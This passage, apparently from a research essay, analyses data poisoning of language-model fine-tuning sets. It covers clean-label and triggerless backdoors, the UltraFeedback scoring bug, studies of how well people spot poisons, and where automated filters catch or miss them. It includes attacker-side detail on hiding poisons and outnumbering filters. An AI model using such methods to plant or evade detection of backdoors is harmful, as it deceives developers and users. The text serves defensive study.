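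So premise 1, that curated sets are small enough to check, was true of LIMA and is still true of the company's dataset, but not of a laboratory's full post-training data if "check" means that people read it. The company cannot count on later training to disable any poisons in its dataset, but a few people can read it.

### Having a model do the reading

A language model can process far more text than a person can read. Ettinger and colleagues give enough detail about Olmo 3's training to estimate what this costs. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter version on 5.5 trillion tokens took 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and another 35 days on 1,024, including time lost to crashes, for a total of about 977,000 GPU-hours. At the $2 per GPU-hour they assume, it cost about $1.95 million, or 36 cents per million tokens.

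Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as reading it, because training also involves calculating how to change the model's weights. A model of the same size running equally efficiently could therefore read a million tokens for about 12 cents. At that price, reading the company's dataset would cost less than $2, all 45 billion tokens of Olmo 3's post-training data about $5,400, and the 5.93-trillion-token pretraining corpus about $710,000.

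These figures cover bare computation and are probably too low for most buyers, since they leave out the model's written verdicts, any reasoning before them and the provider's profit. At a commercial price of $1 per million tokens, the three totals would be $15, $45,000 and $5.9 million. Even then, a laboratory that spends millions on training could easily afford to have a model read all of its post-training data several times.

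Reading the pretraining corpus, by contrast, takes about a third as much compute as training on it, at any scale, if the reading model is as large as the model being trained. A developer can use less compute by choosing a much smaller reading model or reading only a sample, but will then catch fewer poisons.

Premise 1 therefore holds comfortably for machine readers, even for the largest sets in the table. The calculation leaves out the quality of the reading. A model that misses a certain kind of poison will probably miss it on every pass, and people still have to check whatever it flags, including false alarms.

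### The UltraFeedback scoring error

An accidental fault in UltraFeedback, a popular dataset, shows that reading the data can uncover a fault, and how long one can last when nobody reads it. OpenBMB released the dataset on 26 September 2023. GPT-4 had scored the answers in it and written a short critique of each. Developers converted the scores into preference pairs, and a team at Hugging Face trained its chat model Zephyr on them.

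Argilla, a company that makes data-annotation tools, then wanted to train its own model on the same data. Its staff loaded UltraFeedback into their annotation tool, sorted the answers by rating, highest first, and browsed. Some of the top answers were bad. When they displayed GPT-4's critiques next to the scores, they saw harsh criticism of answers that had received 10, the highest score.

They soon found hundreds of such cases, then narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples. Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1* says that they reported the bug to OpenBMB and told the Hugging Face team, which ran an experiment to check Argilla's alternative way of choosing preferred answers. Argilla released its Notus model on 1 December, so the error went unreported for about two months at most.

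The bug affected about 2,000 examples, though later accounts have made it sound larger. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, writes that correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples. Argilla does report a change in about half, but that came from a new scoring method. The company replaced all overall scores with the average of four separate ratings, for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness, instead of repairing the faulty scores.

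The story partly supports the reassuring argument. A few people who looked at the data found a serious error, and the first odd cases served as an alarm, as a find is supposed to, and led them to the rest. They also sorted the data by score instead of reading at random, which brought the faulty answers to the top and made them much easier to find than the formula would suggest.

But this fault was unusually easy to find. If the 2,000 bad scores were in different records of a dataset of about 61,000, a random sample of 90 would have had a 95% chance of including one. For the same chance of including one of 100 poisons, the sample would have to be about 1,800. The bug also put perfect scores beside harsh critiques, so a reader could confirm the error without knowing the subject. An attacker who controlled the whole record would have every reason to make the critique and score agree.

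Argilla's reading also missed that UltraFeedback contained questions from TruthfulQA, a public test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. A model trained on the test's questions can get a misleadingly good score. Argilla had already trained Notus on them when researchers at the Allen Institute for AI pointed out the overlap. Nothing is wrong with any single question as a training example, so noticing the problem requires comparing the dataset with the test rather than just browsing it.

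Zephyr's developers had also trained a successful model on the faulty data, and training results often give developers little reason to go back and read the data. In one of Wu's experiments, swapping 10% of the labels in HH-RLHF at random lowered a reward model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer by only 0.9 percentage points. That 10% is about three times the share of UltraFeedback records that the bug affected, and 50 times the company's 0.2%.

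### What developers check for

Premise 2 is that the owners of curated datasets check them. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) doubt this in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on hidden tampering with AI systems. They think post-training datasets probably get less rigorous vetting and filtering than pretraining datasets, because AI companies know well that outsiders try to poison web text but may underestimate the danger from insiders, who have access to private post-training data.

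This is a plausible guess about where companies focus, but Banerjee and Aarne offer no evidence comparing the two kinds of vetting. Such evidence would be hard to get because the leading companies publish neither their post-training data nor a full account of how they check it.

The open developers describe their checks, which are extensive for post-training data. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA compiled and ran model-written GPU programs and rejected those that failed or gave wrong numbers. A program checked records of agents fixing software bugs for a fixed list of faults, such as forbidden version-control commands, leftover debugging code and edits that the agent never tested. A language model judged the science examples on their format and reasoning. NVIDIA also cut one public collection of web-research records from over 97,000 to about 21,700, but only to remove material without clearance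 for commercial use.

People had a smaller part in this. The clearest case of someone reading individual examples is in the safety data, which NVIDIA translated from English into six languages. A program translated each example back into English and dropped it if it was not similar enough to the original, which removed 10–15% per language. Staff then spot-checked the highest- and lowest-scoring translations to check that the program was dropping the right ones. This is a sensible test of translation quality, but a poison in the English original would pass it in every language if translated faithfully, because the program compares each translation with that original.

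For Olmo 3's pretraining data, by contrast, Ettinger and colleagues built tools to remove duplicates across trillions of tokens and to repeat high-quality text more often. They also released software to fix the problem Argilla ran into by removing test questions from training data. None of these steps has a person or a large model examine each document as closely as NVIDIA's programs examined a piece of GPU code. On this evidence, post-training data seems to be vetted more thoroughly per example than pretraining data, the opposite of what Banerjee and Aarne suspect.

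NVIDIA's checks are thorough, but they target quality problems: code that doesn't run, poor translations and clumsy agents. A careful attacker would submit working code and fluent text. Banerjee and Aarne could therefore still be right about the vetting that matters here, which is checking post-training data for possible tampering.

Independent audits have the same limitation. *Helpful or Safe?* re-scores 500 random items from UltraFeedback to test whether its labels reflect one general standard of quality or a particular choice between helpfulness and safety. This is closer scrutiny than most datasets get, but if UltraFeedback contained 100 poisons, a sample of 500 would have only a 56% chance of including even one. Even if it did, an auditor interested in helpfulness and safety might mistake the poisoned record for another debatable label.

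Premise 2 is therefore partly true. Owners of the open datasets run checks, often on every example, but people read only a few examples, and they read them to judge quality. Publishing the data helps because outsiders then read it for other purposes, and outsiders found both of UltraFeedback's known faults. A company that keeps its fine-tuning data private, as most do for good commercial reasons, has to do all the reading itself.

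The company would also need to know its recognition rate, *s*, because the amount of reading depends so heavily on it. Banerjee and Aarne propose testing automatic filters by planting known bad examples and checking whether the filter catches them, and the same test would work for people. Suppose the company plants 50 imitation poisons, asks its reviewers to look for tampering, and removes the imitations before training. If the reviewers find five, the best estimate of *s* is 10%, but with so few imitations the true rate could easily be anywhere from 4% to 21%. The reviewers would then need to read between 7,000 and 37,000 examples for a 95% chance of finding a real poison, and only if the real poisons are as easy to recognise as the imitations.

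## Poisons that look like good data

An attacker can try to lower the recognition rate, *s*, usually by writing clean-label poisons, which have correct answers. If readers recognise almost none of these poisons, premise 3 fails.

### What makes a correct example a poison

A clean-label poison differs from an ordinary correct example only in the purpose of whoever added it to the dataset, so the same sentence can be a poison in one dataset and ordinary data in another. A reader can check the answer but can't tell from the text why someone added the example.

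| Kind of example | Is the answer correct? | How it got into the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling error | No | A person or program made a mistake |
| Biased sample | Yes | It came from a source that leans one way |
| Honest but unusual opinion | Debatable | The writer believes it |
| Clean-label poison | Yes | Someone wants to change the model's behaviour |

A reviewer who checks answers for errors will catch the labelling error and may argue about the opinion, but will accept the biased sample and the poison. The biased sample can do as much damage as the poison. If a developer takes every review of Bond films from a fan site, the model may learn to treat Bond's name as a sign of approval, even though nobody attacked it. Li and colleagues found that even entirely harmless fine-tuning examples can weaken a chat model's safety training.

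Researchers sometimes call an attack clean-label without checking that its labels are right. In *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison*, You and Lowd (2025) had seven students judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. The students' majority verdict matched the dataset's label for 92.9% of untouched reviews, but for only 17.7% of reviews altered by one well-known attack. That attack rewrites reviews with a different sentence structure, and the rewriting often lost the original meaning, which caused the mismatch. The sample was small, about 20 reviews per attack, but it suggests that some "clean-label" attacks succeed partly because of wrong labels.

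### From images to instructions

The idea began with image classifiers. In 2018, Ali Shafahi and colleagues' *Poison Frogs* attack made tiny changes to correctly labelled pictures so that a classifier trained on them would misclassify one particular picture. The same year, Alexander Turner and colleagues planted a backdoor using correctly labelled pictures that contained a trigger pattern.

Readers can see any change to the words of a text, unlike small changes to an image's pixels. *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels* (2021) adapted clean-label poisoning from images to text by replacing words with synonyms. Wan and colleagues did not need to disguise the poisons in their clean-label attack on instruction data, because these were positive texts about James Bond with the label "positive".

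Researchers fine-tuned models of 770 million to 11 billion parameters on ten datasets of about 500 examples each, half about sentiment and half about toxic language. They poisoned five of the datasets. They then inserted James Bond's name into hostile texts from 13 other tasks and counted how often the models classified these texts as positive or harmless.

With 100 dirty-label poisons, the models got 92.8% of the hostile texts wrong, compared with 55.6% for 100 clean-label poisons. The clean-label rate rose to 71.6% with 200 poisons and 77.6% with 400, still below the rate for 100 dirty-label poisons. The smallest model was much less susceptible to clean-label poisons, getting 24.8% of the texts wrong.

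These 100 poisons made up about 2% of the training data, ten times the share in the company's dataset. Souly's experiments suggest that the share matters little, but they used poisons with visibly bad answers, such as compliance with harmful requests. Nobody seems to have tested whether the number of clean-label poisons needed also stays steady as the dataset grows.

Wan and colleagues wrote that human annotators would miss clean-label poisons, but did not test this. One of their examples is "Hey James Bond!", labelled positive. The label is defensible, but the text is odd for a sentiment dataset, and a reader who found several like it might wonder where they came from.

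### How correct examples teach a false rule

Training rewards a model for predicting the right answer, whichever features of the input it uses. Wan and colleagues explain the effect with a very simple classifier, which gives each word or short phrase a weight and adds the weights up:

P(positive) = σ(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …)

Here *x* is how often a word appears, *w* is its weight, and σ converts the total into a probability. Training on a positive review raises the weights of all the words in it. Words like "film" also occur in negative reviews, which push their weights back down. If "Bond" occurs only in positive reviews, nothing pushes its weight down, and the weight can grow large enough to outweigh hostile words elsewhere in a text.

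Every review in this example has the right label, but together they falsely imply that nobody dislikes Bond. Dirty-label poisons teach this pattern faster because the other words in each review suggest a negative label, which leaves Bond's name as the only explanation for the positive one.

The clean examples around a poison also affect what a model learns from it, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show in *Homeopathic Learning*. Each of their poisons was a request to name a bird, from a user called Michael, answered with an obsolete American bird name from an 1838 book. Such answers are unusual but not exactly wrong. After training on 600 of these poisons alone, two small open models answered general questions from Michael in a 19th-century manner at most 10% of the time.

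Clarke and colleagues then added 20,000 clean examples, in which users with other names asked for a bird and got a name still in use. The share of old-fashioned answers to Michael rose to 71.9% in one model and 77.3% in the other, while other users rarely got such answers. With only 100 poisons in a dataset of the same size, the second model's rate was 7.7%, so the attack needed more than 100 poisons to work often.

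Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a simple regression model. When the data contains only poisons, the bird question and the name Michael always appear together, so the model cannot separate their effects and attributes the old-fashioned answers mostly to the question. Adding clean examples that pair the same question with modern answers leaves the name as the explanation. The refusals in Souly's dataset may have helped that attack in a similar way.

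A reviewer could therefore examine a suspicious batch on its own, even train a test model on it, and wrongly conclude that it was harmless. The test would have to include clean examples of the same kind.

### Poisons with no trigger phrase

Wan's poisons all contain the same name, which a reader could notice and search for. In task-level poisoning, the attacker links the unwanted behaviour to a kind of request instead. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) trained models to mention a chosen country, year, animal or person whenever they wrote a poem. They mixed 10 poisoned poems with 1,000 clean examples of 20 other tasks and fine-tuned 12 open models of 2 to 32 billion parameters on the mixture.

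On average, 38.8% of the trained models' poems contained the planted content. With the version of the attack that worked best on each model, the rate exceeded 70% for 11 of the 12 models. The planted content appeared in under 0.5% of answers to unrelated tasks, so an ordinary test would probably miss it.

Some poisons taught the models a whole category of words instead of a single word. In one case, the ten poems mentioned seven different years. The trained models used 39 different years on average, and 82% of the years they used were not in the poisons. The models had learned to mention years in general, so searching the dataset for a frequently repeated word might not reveal this kind of attack.

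The results depend heavily on the training method. They come from LoRA, a popular kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original model's weights fixed. When Sun and colleagues trained all the weights instead, the average success rate fell from 43.1% to 4.7%.

Sun and colleagues' setup casts doubt on their claim that their poisons are indistinguishable from clean examples. Only a language model judged how natural the poems were. When the target was a single word, the researchers wrote it in capitals, and in the stronger versions it appeared five times in each poem. The clean data also contained no examples of the target task, so a reviewer who grouped the dataset by task would find ten poems that all mentioned GUATEMALA. Adding clean poems would make the poisons harder to spot but might also weaken them, and Sun and colleagues did not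 test this.

*Localize-and-Detect*, which builds on this work, used 10, 30 or 50 poisons and counted an attack as successful if at least 60% of responses contained the planted content. Of 108 attacks on one 8-billion-parameter model, 53 succeeded, but only 3 of the 36 aimed at long stories did. The behaviour also spread further than *PoisonForge* suggests. In 23 of the 108 resulting models, the planted content appeared in at least 60% of responses to at least one task the attack had not targeted. The paper is mainly about auditing trained models, and its audits found strong attacks more easily than weak ones.

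The poisons in Furukawa and Oprea's *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) fit in better with the data around them. The attacker wants the model to reveal questions that other people contributed to its training data, and submits examples that are neither false nor harmful. Some are ordinary problems with solutions. Others are requests for a question on some topic, such as matrices, each answered with a suitable question.

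Furukawa and Oprea added 50 to 200 such poisons to 5,040 clean examples. In one of the strongest cases, 50 poisons let an attacker recover 8.84% of other people's questions almost word for word, up from 2.38%. Automatic filters missed most of the poisons. A human reader might notice that some "answers" were questions, but would probably take them for harmless exercise-writing.

Developers can train a model to predict only the answers or both the instructions and the answers, and this choice affects these two attacks in opposite ways. Including the instructions cut the average success of Sun's attack from 38.6% to 17.7%. Training only on the answers reduced the leak that Furukawa and Oprea studied, though their poisons still made the leak worse in most cases.

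### Two hundred favourable answers about one company

Suppose the dataset of 50,000 examples contains 200 about Norvane, a fictional kettle maker, and all 200 are accurate and favourable. In one, a user asks how to deal with limescale, and the answer correctly mentions that Norvane's filter lifts out for cleaning. In another, a user asks which kettles have long guarantees, and the answer lists three, with Norvane first.

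A reviewer would struggle to object to any of these answers, because they are accurate and relevant and their praise is mild. The limescale answer doesn't mention that other brands also have removable filters, or that Norvane's kettles are expensive. But almost every short answer leaves something out, and a rule strict enough to reject this one would also reject much of the clean data.

The owner can spot the problem by comparing Norvane with similar companies. If each rival appears in about 20 examples, Norvane's 200 stand out, and so does the fact that all of them are favourable. Suppose 60% of the answers about rivals are favourable. A reviewer who reads a random sample of 1,500 examples should expect to see six about Norvane. At the rivals' rate, the chance that all six would be favourable is 0.6^6, or about 5%, so in a dataset that mentions dozens of companies, a few would get six favourable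 answers out of six by luck. The chance that all 200 would be favourable is practically zero, even if some of the answers came from the same source.

So a comparison across the whole dataset can reveal what a sample misses. By the earlier estimate, a language model could read all 50,000 examples for about $15 and record the tone of every mention of a company. Knowing what to compare is harder, because the attacker might be promoting a country, a medicine or a piece of software instead, and an owner who compares enough things will find many that look lopsided by chance.

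The comparison also can't show why the data is lopsided. Norvane might be popular, or the owner might have used Norvane's help pages as a source. But the owner can fix the imbalance without knowing the reason, either by removing most of the 200 answers or by adding accurate criticism of Norvane. Clarke's results suggest that adding balanced answers about other kettles would be a mistake, because the contrast could teach the model to associate praise with Norvane's name. Nobody has tested this on brand preferences.

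It is also uncertain whether the 200 answers would work. If the attacker wants the model to praise Norvane when a user mentions it, the name acts as a trigger, as Bond's did for Wan. But Wan's 71.6% with 200 poisons came from simple classification and a dataset a tenth of the size. If the attacker wants the model to bring up Norvane whenever someone asks about kettles, the attack is closer to *PoisonForge*. *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (2023) studies a similar goal, changing the tone of open-ended answers about one topic, and checks the effect against answers about other topics.

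### How well people recognise poisons

There is very little direct evidence on whether people can spot clean-label poisons in instruction data. Wan, Sun, Furukawa and their co-authors did not test this with people. The studies that did test people mostly used images, film reviews or computer code.

The largest study is by Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*. They hired 48 people from three data-labelling companies, and each checked 1,000 small images, 10% of them poisoned. The labellers caught about 92% of the poisons when the attacker had changed only the label, but missed over 86% when the attacker had changed only the image. They also flagged about 9% of the clean images, so they did little better than guessing on the image-only poisons. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), 20 people who knew what to look for did no better than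 chance at picking the one poisoned image out of five.

Poisons may be easier to spot in text, where nothing is literally invisible. After labelling the reviews, You and Lowd's seven students looked for poisons on pages of 20 reviews, half of them poisoned. They missed 22% of the poisons when the attacker had inserted the same out-of-place phrase into each one, and 94% when the attacker had only paraphrased the reviews. You and Lowd's own attack used a single stylistic feature as its trigger, such as short, choppy sentences, and the students missed 45% to 76% of its poisons, depending on the feature.

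Real reviewers would probably miss more poisoned examples than the students did. The students had already spent about two and a half hours on related tasks with similar poisoned reviews. Half of what they saw was poisoned, compared with one example in 500 in the company's dataset.

Smaller studies had similar results. *SteganoBackdoor* (2025) reports that two of six doctoral students found the one poison among 100 short texts, but it draws no conclusion from such a small test. In *SABER* (2024), people spent an average of 21 minutes looking for the subtler poisons in coding prompts, compared with 10 to 14 minutes for cruder ones. Three software engineers in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) found fewer of the subtler poisons than of the cruder ones.

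Some studies use the wrong question to test whether people can spot poisons. In *Triggerless Backdoor Attack*, three people judged whether a person or a machine had written each text. That judgment would be little help with modern datasets, since models write many of the clean answers too. In *Silent Branding Attack* (2025), which hid brand logos in images, people said whether they would accept each image for training, which is much closer to a reviewer's decision.

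### What concealment costs the attacker

Wan's clean-label attack needed more poisons than the dirty-label one and still had a weaker effect. Sun and colleagues also found that subtler poisons were less effective. Mentioning the planted word once per poem instead of five times cut average success from 57.7% to 26.0%. Putting the single mention in a text of 1,000 words instead of 500 cut it further, to 11.4%.

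You and Lowd's results are less reassuring. The plain paraphrases that students missed 94% of the time succeeded in only 10.9% of tests. But two versions of their own attack succeeded in over 97% of tests, and students still missed 64% of the poisons. The two versions that students missed most often, at 72% and 76%, succeeded in 72% and 83% of tests. So an attacker could hide many of the poisons without losing much effect, at least with 5% of the training data poisoned.

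The chance of finding a poison by reading depends on *s* × *k*, the recognition rate times the number of poisons. An attacker gains nothing by making poisons four times harder to recognise if the attack then needs four times as many. Suppose reviewers recognise 92% of dirty-label poisons, as Zeng's labellers did with mislabelled images, and 24% of clean-label ones, as students did with the best-hidden version of You and Lowd's attack. Then *s* × *k* is 92 for 100 dirty-label poisons and 96 for 400 clean-label ones, so the two attacks are about equally likely to be found. These rates come from very different tests, so the close match is partly luck.

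If reviewers recognise only 14% of clean-label poisons, about the most that Zeng's labellers managed with altered images, *s* × *k* for the 400 poisons falls to 56. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, they would have to read about 2,700 of the company's 50,000 examples, which is still less than six days' work for one person. But if they also wrongly flagged 9% of the clean examples, as those labellers did, they would flag roughly 240 clean examples along with about three real poisons.

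## What automated screening catches and misses

Reviewers who read a sample of the company's 50,000 examples will never see most of the poisons and will wrongly flag some clean examples. A filter also makes mistakes, but it can check the whole dataset. However, it finds only the poisons that show a measurable sign someone chose in advance, so premise 4, that filters catch what people miss, can hold only for those poisons.

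### What each kind of filter looks for

The simplest filters count words. The one that Draganov and colleagues built compares a suspect dataset with a reference dataset that the owner believes to be clean. For each word *w*, it calculates

ratio(*w*) = *f*(*w*, suspect) / (*f*(*w*, reference) + 1/*N*)

Here *f* is the word's share of all the words in a dataset, and *N* is the size of the reference dataset. The 1/*N* term prevents division by zero. The filter removes every example that contains a word whose ratio is above a threshold.

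Comparing word counts in a suspect dataset and a reference dataset works best on triggers that nobody would otherwise write. Suppose the two datasets have the same number of words, and each word's ratio is its count in the suspect dataset divided by one more than its count in the reference dataset. If an attacker puts a made-up word once into each of 100 poisons, and it never appears in the reference dataset, its ratio is 100. If the trigger is a real name that appears 120 times in the suspect dataset and 20 times in the reference dataset, its ratio is only 5.7, and plenty of harmless words may score as high.

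Perplexity, which Souly and colleagues used to measure gibberish in a model's output, can also serve as a filter for training data. For a text of *L* tokens to which a language model gives the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_*L*,

perplexity = exp(−(log *p*₁ + … + log *p*_*L*) / *L*)

Perplexity filters give fluent prose a low score and garbled text a high one. Developers also use quality classifiers, small models that sort documents into good and bad writing. Both methods rely on the poison being badly written.

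Loss filters use the model that the developer is fine-tuning. After a little training, they flag the examples with the highest loss, which is the error that training reduces and, for a language model, the logarithm of the perplexity. The simple word-weighing classifier that Wan and colleagues used to explain their attack also shows why poisons might stand out. If the classifier gives a poison's label the probability *p*, the loss is −log *p*, and the example pushes up the trigger's weight in proportion to 1 − *p*. Both quantities grow as *p* shrinks, so the examples that teach the false rule fastest also have the highest loss.

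Other filters work on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a neural network uses to represent examples. Similar examples get similar numbers. Activation clustering sorts the embeddings into groups and flags a group that looks separate from the rest. The spectral-signatures method finds the direction in which the embeddings vary most and flags the examples furthest from the average along it. Both methods assume that the embeddings of poisoned examples differ noticeably from those of clean ones.

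Screening results depend on which network supplies the numbers. The original methods used a model that had already been trained on the suspect data and had learned to treat the trigger as important. Draganov and colleagues used a general-purpose text encoder that was not trained on the poisons. Its numbers probably reflect topic and wording more than anything else.

A judge is a language model that checks each example and flags suspicious ones. Draganov's basic judge, GPT-5.1-mini, first read up to 1,000 random examples and listed any suspicious themes, then checked every example against that list. A random sample of 1,000 examples from the company's dataset would contain two poisons on average. About one sample in seven would contain none, and the judge could then only guess at a theme.

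Poison classifiers learn from labelled poisons and clean examples, so they depend on new attacks resembling the ones in their training data. Draganov and colleagues gave their classifier an unrealistic advantage by training it on poisons from the same attack it had to stop.

Data attribution traces a trained model's behaviour back to the training examples that did most to cause it. Banerjee and Aarne consider data auditing underdeveloped, but they think that finding the examples behind one known bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, is easier than finding poisons in general. Developers can use attribution without a theory of what a poison looks like, but they must first have seen the bad behaviour, which is unlikely if a secret trigger controls it.

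### Where filters work

Draganov and colleagues tested their filters on other people's attacks before trying them on their own. One was a conventional backdoor with the made-up trigger word "BadMagick", and both basic filters caught every poison.

| Dataset | Word-frequency filter: poisons caught | Its false alarms | Judge: poisons caught | Its false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean answers, no poison | – | 3.6% | – | 7.8% |
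| "BadMagick" trigger | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 6.0% |
| Facts about Hitler | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0.07% |
| Israeli dishes | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The judge's false alarms in the "BadMagick" data (6.0%) came from examples that lacked the trigger but showed other undesirable behaviour, so the dataset's owner might want to remove them anyway.

For the last two datasets, the filters had information that a real owner would not have. The judge received a description of the attack, and the word-frequency filter used a clean version of the same dataset as its reference. Both filters found all of the Hitler dataset, which leads a model to take on Hitler's persona. In the dishes dataset, the judge caught every poison, but the word-frequency filter missed them all. These results show that a judge can find an attack when given a description of it, but not that it would have found the attack without one.

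Filters also did well against the poisons that *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) planted in pretraining data. The poisons were meant to let a dataset's owner prove that somebody had trained a model on it. They made a model give a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the training text. Poisoned tokens made up less than 0.005% of the data, but the poisons were strings of mostly unrelated words, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier from NVIDIA rated every one as low quality.

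Bouaziz and colleagues conclude that a developer could easily filter out the poisons by either perplexity or quality. But they didn't try to hide the poisons, and they don't report how much clean text the same filters would reject. That figure matters because a classifier could catch every poison while also rating half the web as low quality.

Older attacks on simpler models failed against filters too. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested several existing attacks against five filters, and none got through. The attacks' designers had mostly not considered that a defender might filter the data. Some attacks on language models probably have the same flaw. Souly's pretraining poisons, for example, each contained several hundred random tokens, which a perplexity filter should flag.

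So basic filters are well worth running. They cost little and should stop an attacker who copies a published method without adapting it.

### Where filters fail

Wan and colleagues tested a loss filter on their own attack. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model for two epochs (passes over the data) on about 5,000 examples, including 100 dirty-label poisons, and then ranked the examples by loss. Removing the 6.3% with the highest loss, about 315 examples, removed half of the poisons. Roughly one in six of the removed examples was a poison.

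After retraining on the data left after filtering, the model misclassified 35.2% of the hostile texts about James Bond, down from 92.8%, and its accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by 3.0%. Stopping the original training after two epochs, without filtering, lowered the misclassification rate to 21.4% but reduced accuracy by 4.5%.

How well the filter works depends heavily on when the developer measures the loss. Before any fine-tuning, nearly every example has a high loss, and removing half of the poisons meant removing 22.4% of the data. After six epochs, the model had learned the poisons too, and removing half of them meant removing 53.2% of the data, slightly worse than deleting examples at random. A developer who doesn't know which examples are poisons can't tell which epoch is best for measuring the loss.

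A later study, *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025), seems to show that loss filters also fail against a class of poisons. It taught models to refuse harmless questions about a chosen group or topic, such as men or the Democratic Party. In a dataset of 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned, discarding the half with the highest loss removed only 48% of the poisons.

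Al Mamun and colleagues suggest that chat models can already refuse, so they learn these poisons easily. This is plausible, and it would make loss filters less useful, because an attacker could choose any behaviour the model already has. But they measured the loss after six epochs, and Wan's filter was equally useless after six epochs against quite different poisons. The experiment would have to be repeated at two epochs to show whether refusals are harder to catch.

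Anomaly detectors did poorly on the poisons of Furukawa and Oprea, which make a model reveal other people's training questions. The test set had 100 poisons among 5,040 harmless mathematics examples. Furukawa and Oprea used three detectors that flag the least typical text, and applied each one to the questions, to the answers and to both together. They mostly report the results as F1 scores, which combine the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged examples that really are poisons:

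F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

Five of the nine set-ups found no poisons and scored 0, where a perfect filter would score 1. The best one looked only at the answers and scored 0.378. It caught 38.8% of the poisons, and 36.9% of the examples it flagged were poisons. Even this score slightly overstates how well the detectors would work in practice, because Furukawa and Oprea set them to flag 2% of the examples, about the true share of poisons, which a real owner would not know.

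The best detector left more than 60% of the poisons in place, so it did not clean the dataset. It did work quite well as an alarm, since nearly 40 of the about 100 examples it flagged were poisons. Many of these poisons have a question where the answer should be, which is probably why the detector did better when it was run on the answers alone. A reviewer who saw dozens of such "answers" in one short list would have good reason to ask where they came from.

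The language-model judge in the same test did no better than picking examples at random, catching 4.1% of the poisons with a precision of 1.7%. It assessed whether each example suited the task, answered the request, was safe and respected privacy. The poisons were relevant and harmless when read one at a time, so a judge that screens for relevance and harm will probably pass them.

Draganov's filters also failed on the encoded attack they were really meant to stop. The word-frequency filter and the judge each caught less than 6% of its poisons.

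### What the error rates mean for 50,000 examples

Suppose the company runs a filter that catches 90% of poisons and wrongly flags 5% of clean examples, which is close to the false-alarm rates Draganov and colleagues measured. The filter flags 90 of the 100 poisons and 2,495 of the 49,900 clean examples, so about one in 29 flagged examples is a poison. The other 10 poisons stay in the dataset.

The company could delete everything the filter flagged without reading it. This would remove about 5% of the data and leave 10 poisons, and by Souly's fitted equation the attack would then succeed only about 8% of the time. A filter that caught half of the poisons would be nearly useless by the same equation, because the attack would still succeed more than 85% of the time with the remaining 50. Removing half of the poisons did help in Wan and colleagues' experiments, so the threshold varies between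 attacks.

Deleting flagged examples can do more harm than one would expect from the 5%, because false alarms are not spread evenly. On some of Draganov's datasets, the word-frequency filter flagged computer code because of its formatting. Deleting those examples could make a company's model worse at programming.

It might be better to have someone read the flagged examples. About 3.5% of them are poisons, compared with 0.2% of the whole dataset. A reviewer who recognises one poison in ten would need to read about 860 flagged examples for a 95% chance of finding one, instead of about 15,000 chosen at random. This assumes that flagged poisons are as hard for a person to recognise as the others, though they may well be easier.

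The company might also learn something just by counting flags. If a clean dataset of this size would produce about 2,500 flags and this one produces 2,585, the extra 85 could be a sign of poisoning. But the number of false alarms varies by chance. For a dataset of *n* examples with *k* poisons, a detection rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *a*, the excess measured in standard deviations is about

*k* × (*d* − *a*) / √(*n* × *a* × (1 − *a*))

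The table compares the company's dataset with the corpus of about 155 million documents from Souly's largest pretraining run, using the same filter on both.

| | Company's dataset | Web corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Examples or documents | 50,000 | 155 million |
| Poisons | 100 | 250 |
| Poisons flagged | 90 | 225 |
| Clean items flagged | 2,495 | 7.75 million |
| Poisons among flagged items | 1 in 29 | 1 in 34,000 |
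| Extra flags due to the poisons | 85 | about 210 |
| One standard deviation of chance variation | 49 | 2,700 |

In the web corpus, the extra flags are less than a tenth of a standard deviation, too few to notice. In the company's dataset, they come to 1.7 standard deviations, which is suggestive, but about one clean dataset in 25 would show as large an excess by chance. With a more precise filter that has a false-alarm rate of 1%, the company's excess would be four standard deviations, which almost never happens by chance, but the excess in the web corpus would still be too small to notice.

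All of this requires the company to know the false-alarm rate, which is hard because the rate varies between datasets. Draganov and colleagues set their word-frequency filter to flag 5% of a clean dataset, Dolly. The same filter then flagged 3.6% of another clean dataset and none of the clean examples in the "BadMagick" data. In a dataset of 50,000, the difference between 5% and 3.6% is 700 flags, eight times the excess the company is looking for. To measure the rate well enough, the company would need a clean dataset of the same kind and about the same size.

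Comparing suppliers is more practical. If one supplier provided 500 examples, including all 100 poisons, the filter would flag about 110 of them, compared with about 25 of 500 from any other supplier. The company could see that difference without knowing the exact false-alarm rate, as long as the suppliers did similar work.

An attacker who expects a filter can send more poisons. Banerjee and Aarne consider a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens and assume that an attack needs 250 poisoned documents, or about 287,000 tokens, to survive filtering. If a filter removes 99.9% of poisons, the attacker must plant about 287 million tokens, which is only 0.00029% of the corpus. They conclude that even extraordinarily accurate filters would let through enough poisons for the attack to work.

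The same calculation gives a very different result for a small dataset. By Souly's equation, about 33 poisons would give an attacker an 80% success rate against the company. For 33 to get past a filter that removes 99.9% of poisons, the attacker would have to supply 33,000, or two-thirds of the dataset. Even a filter that removes 99% would require 3,300, and few contributors could supply that many unnoticed. If filters this accurate existed, the dataset's small size would make up for how few poisons an attacker needs.

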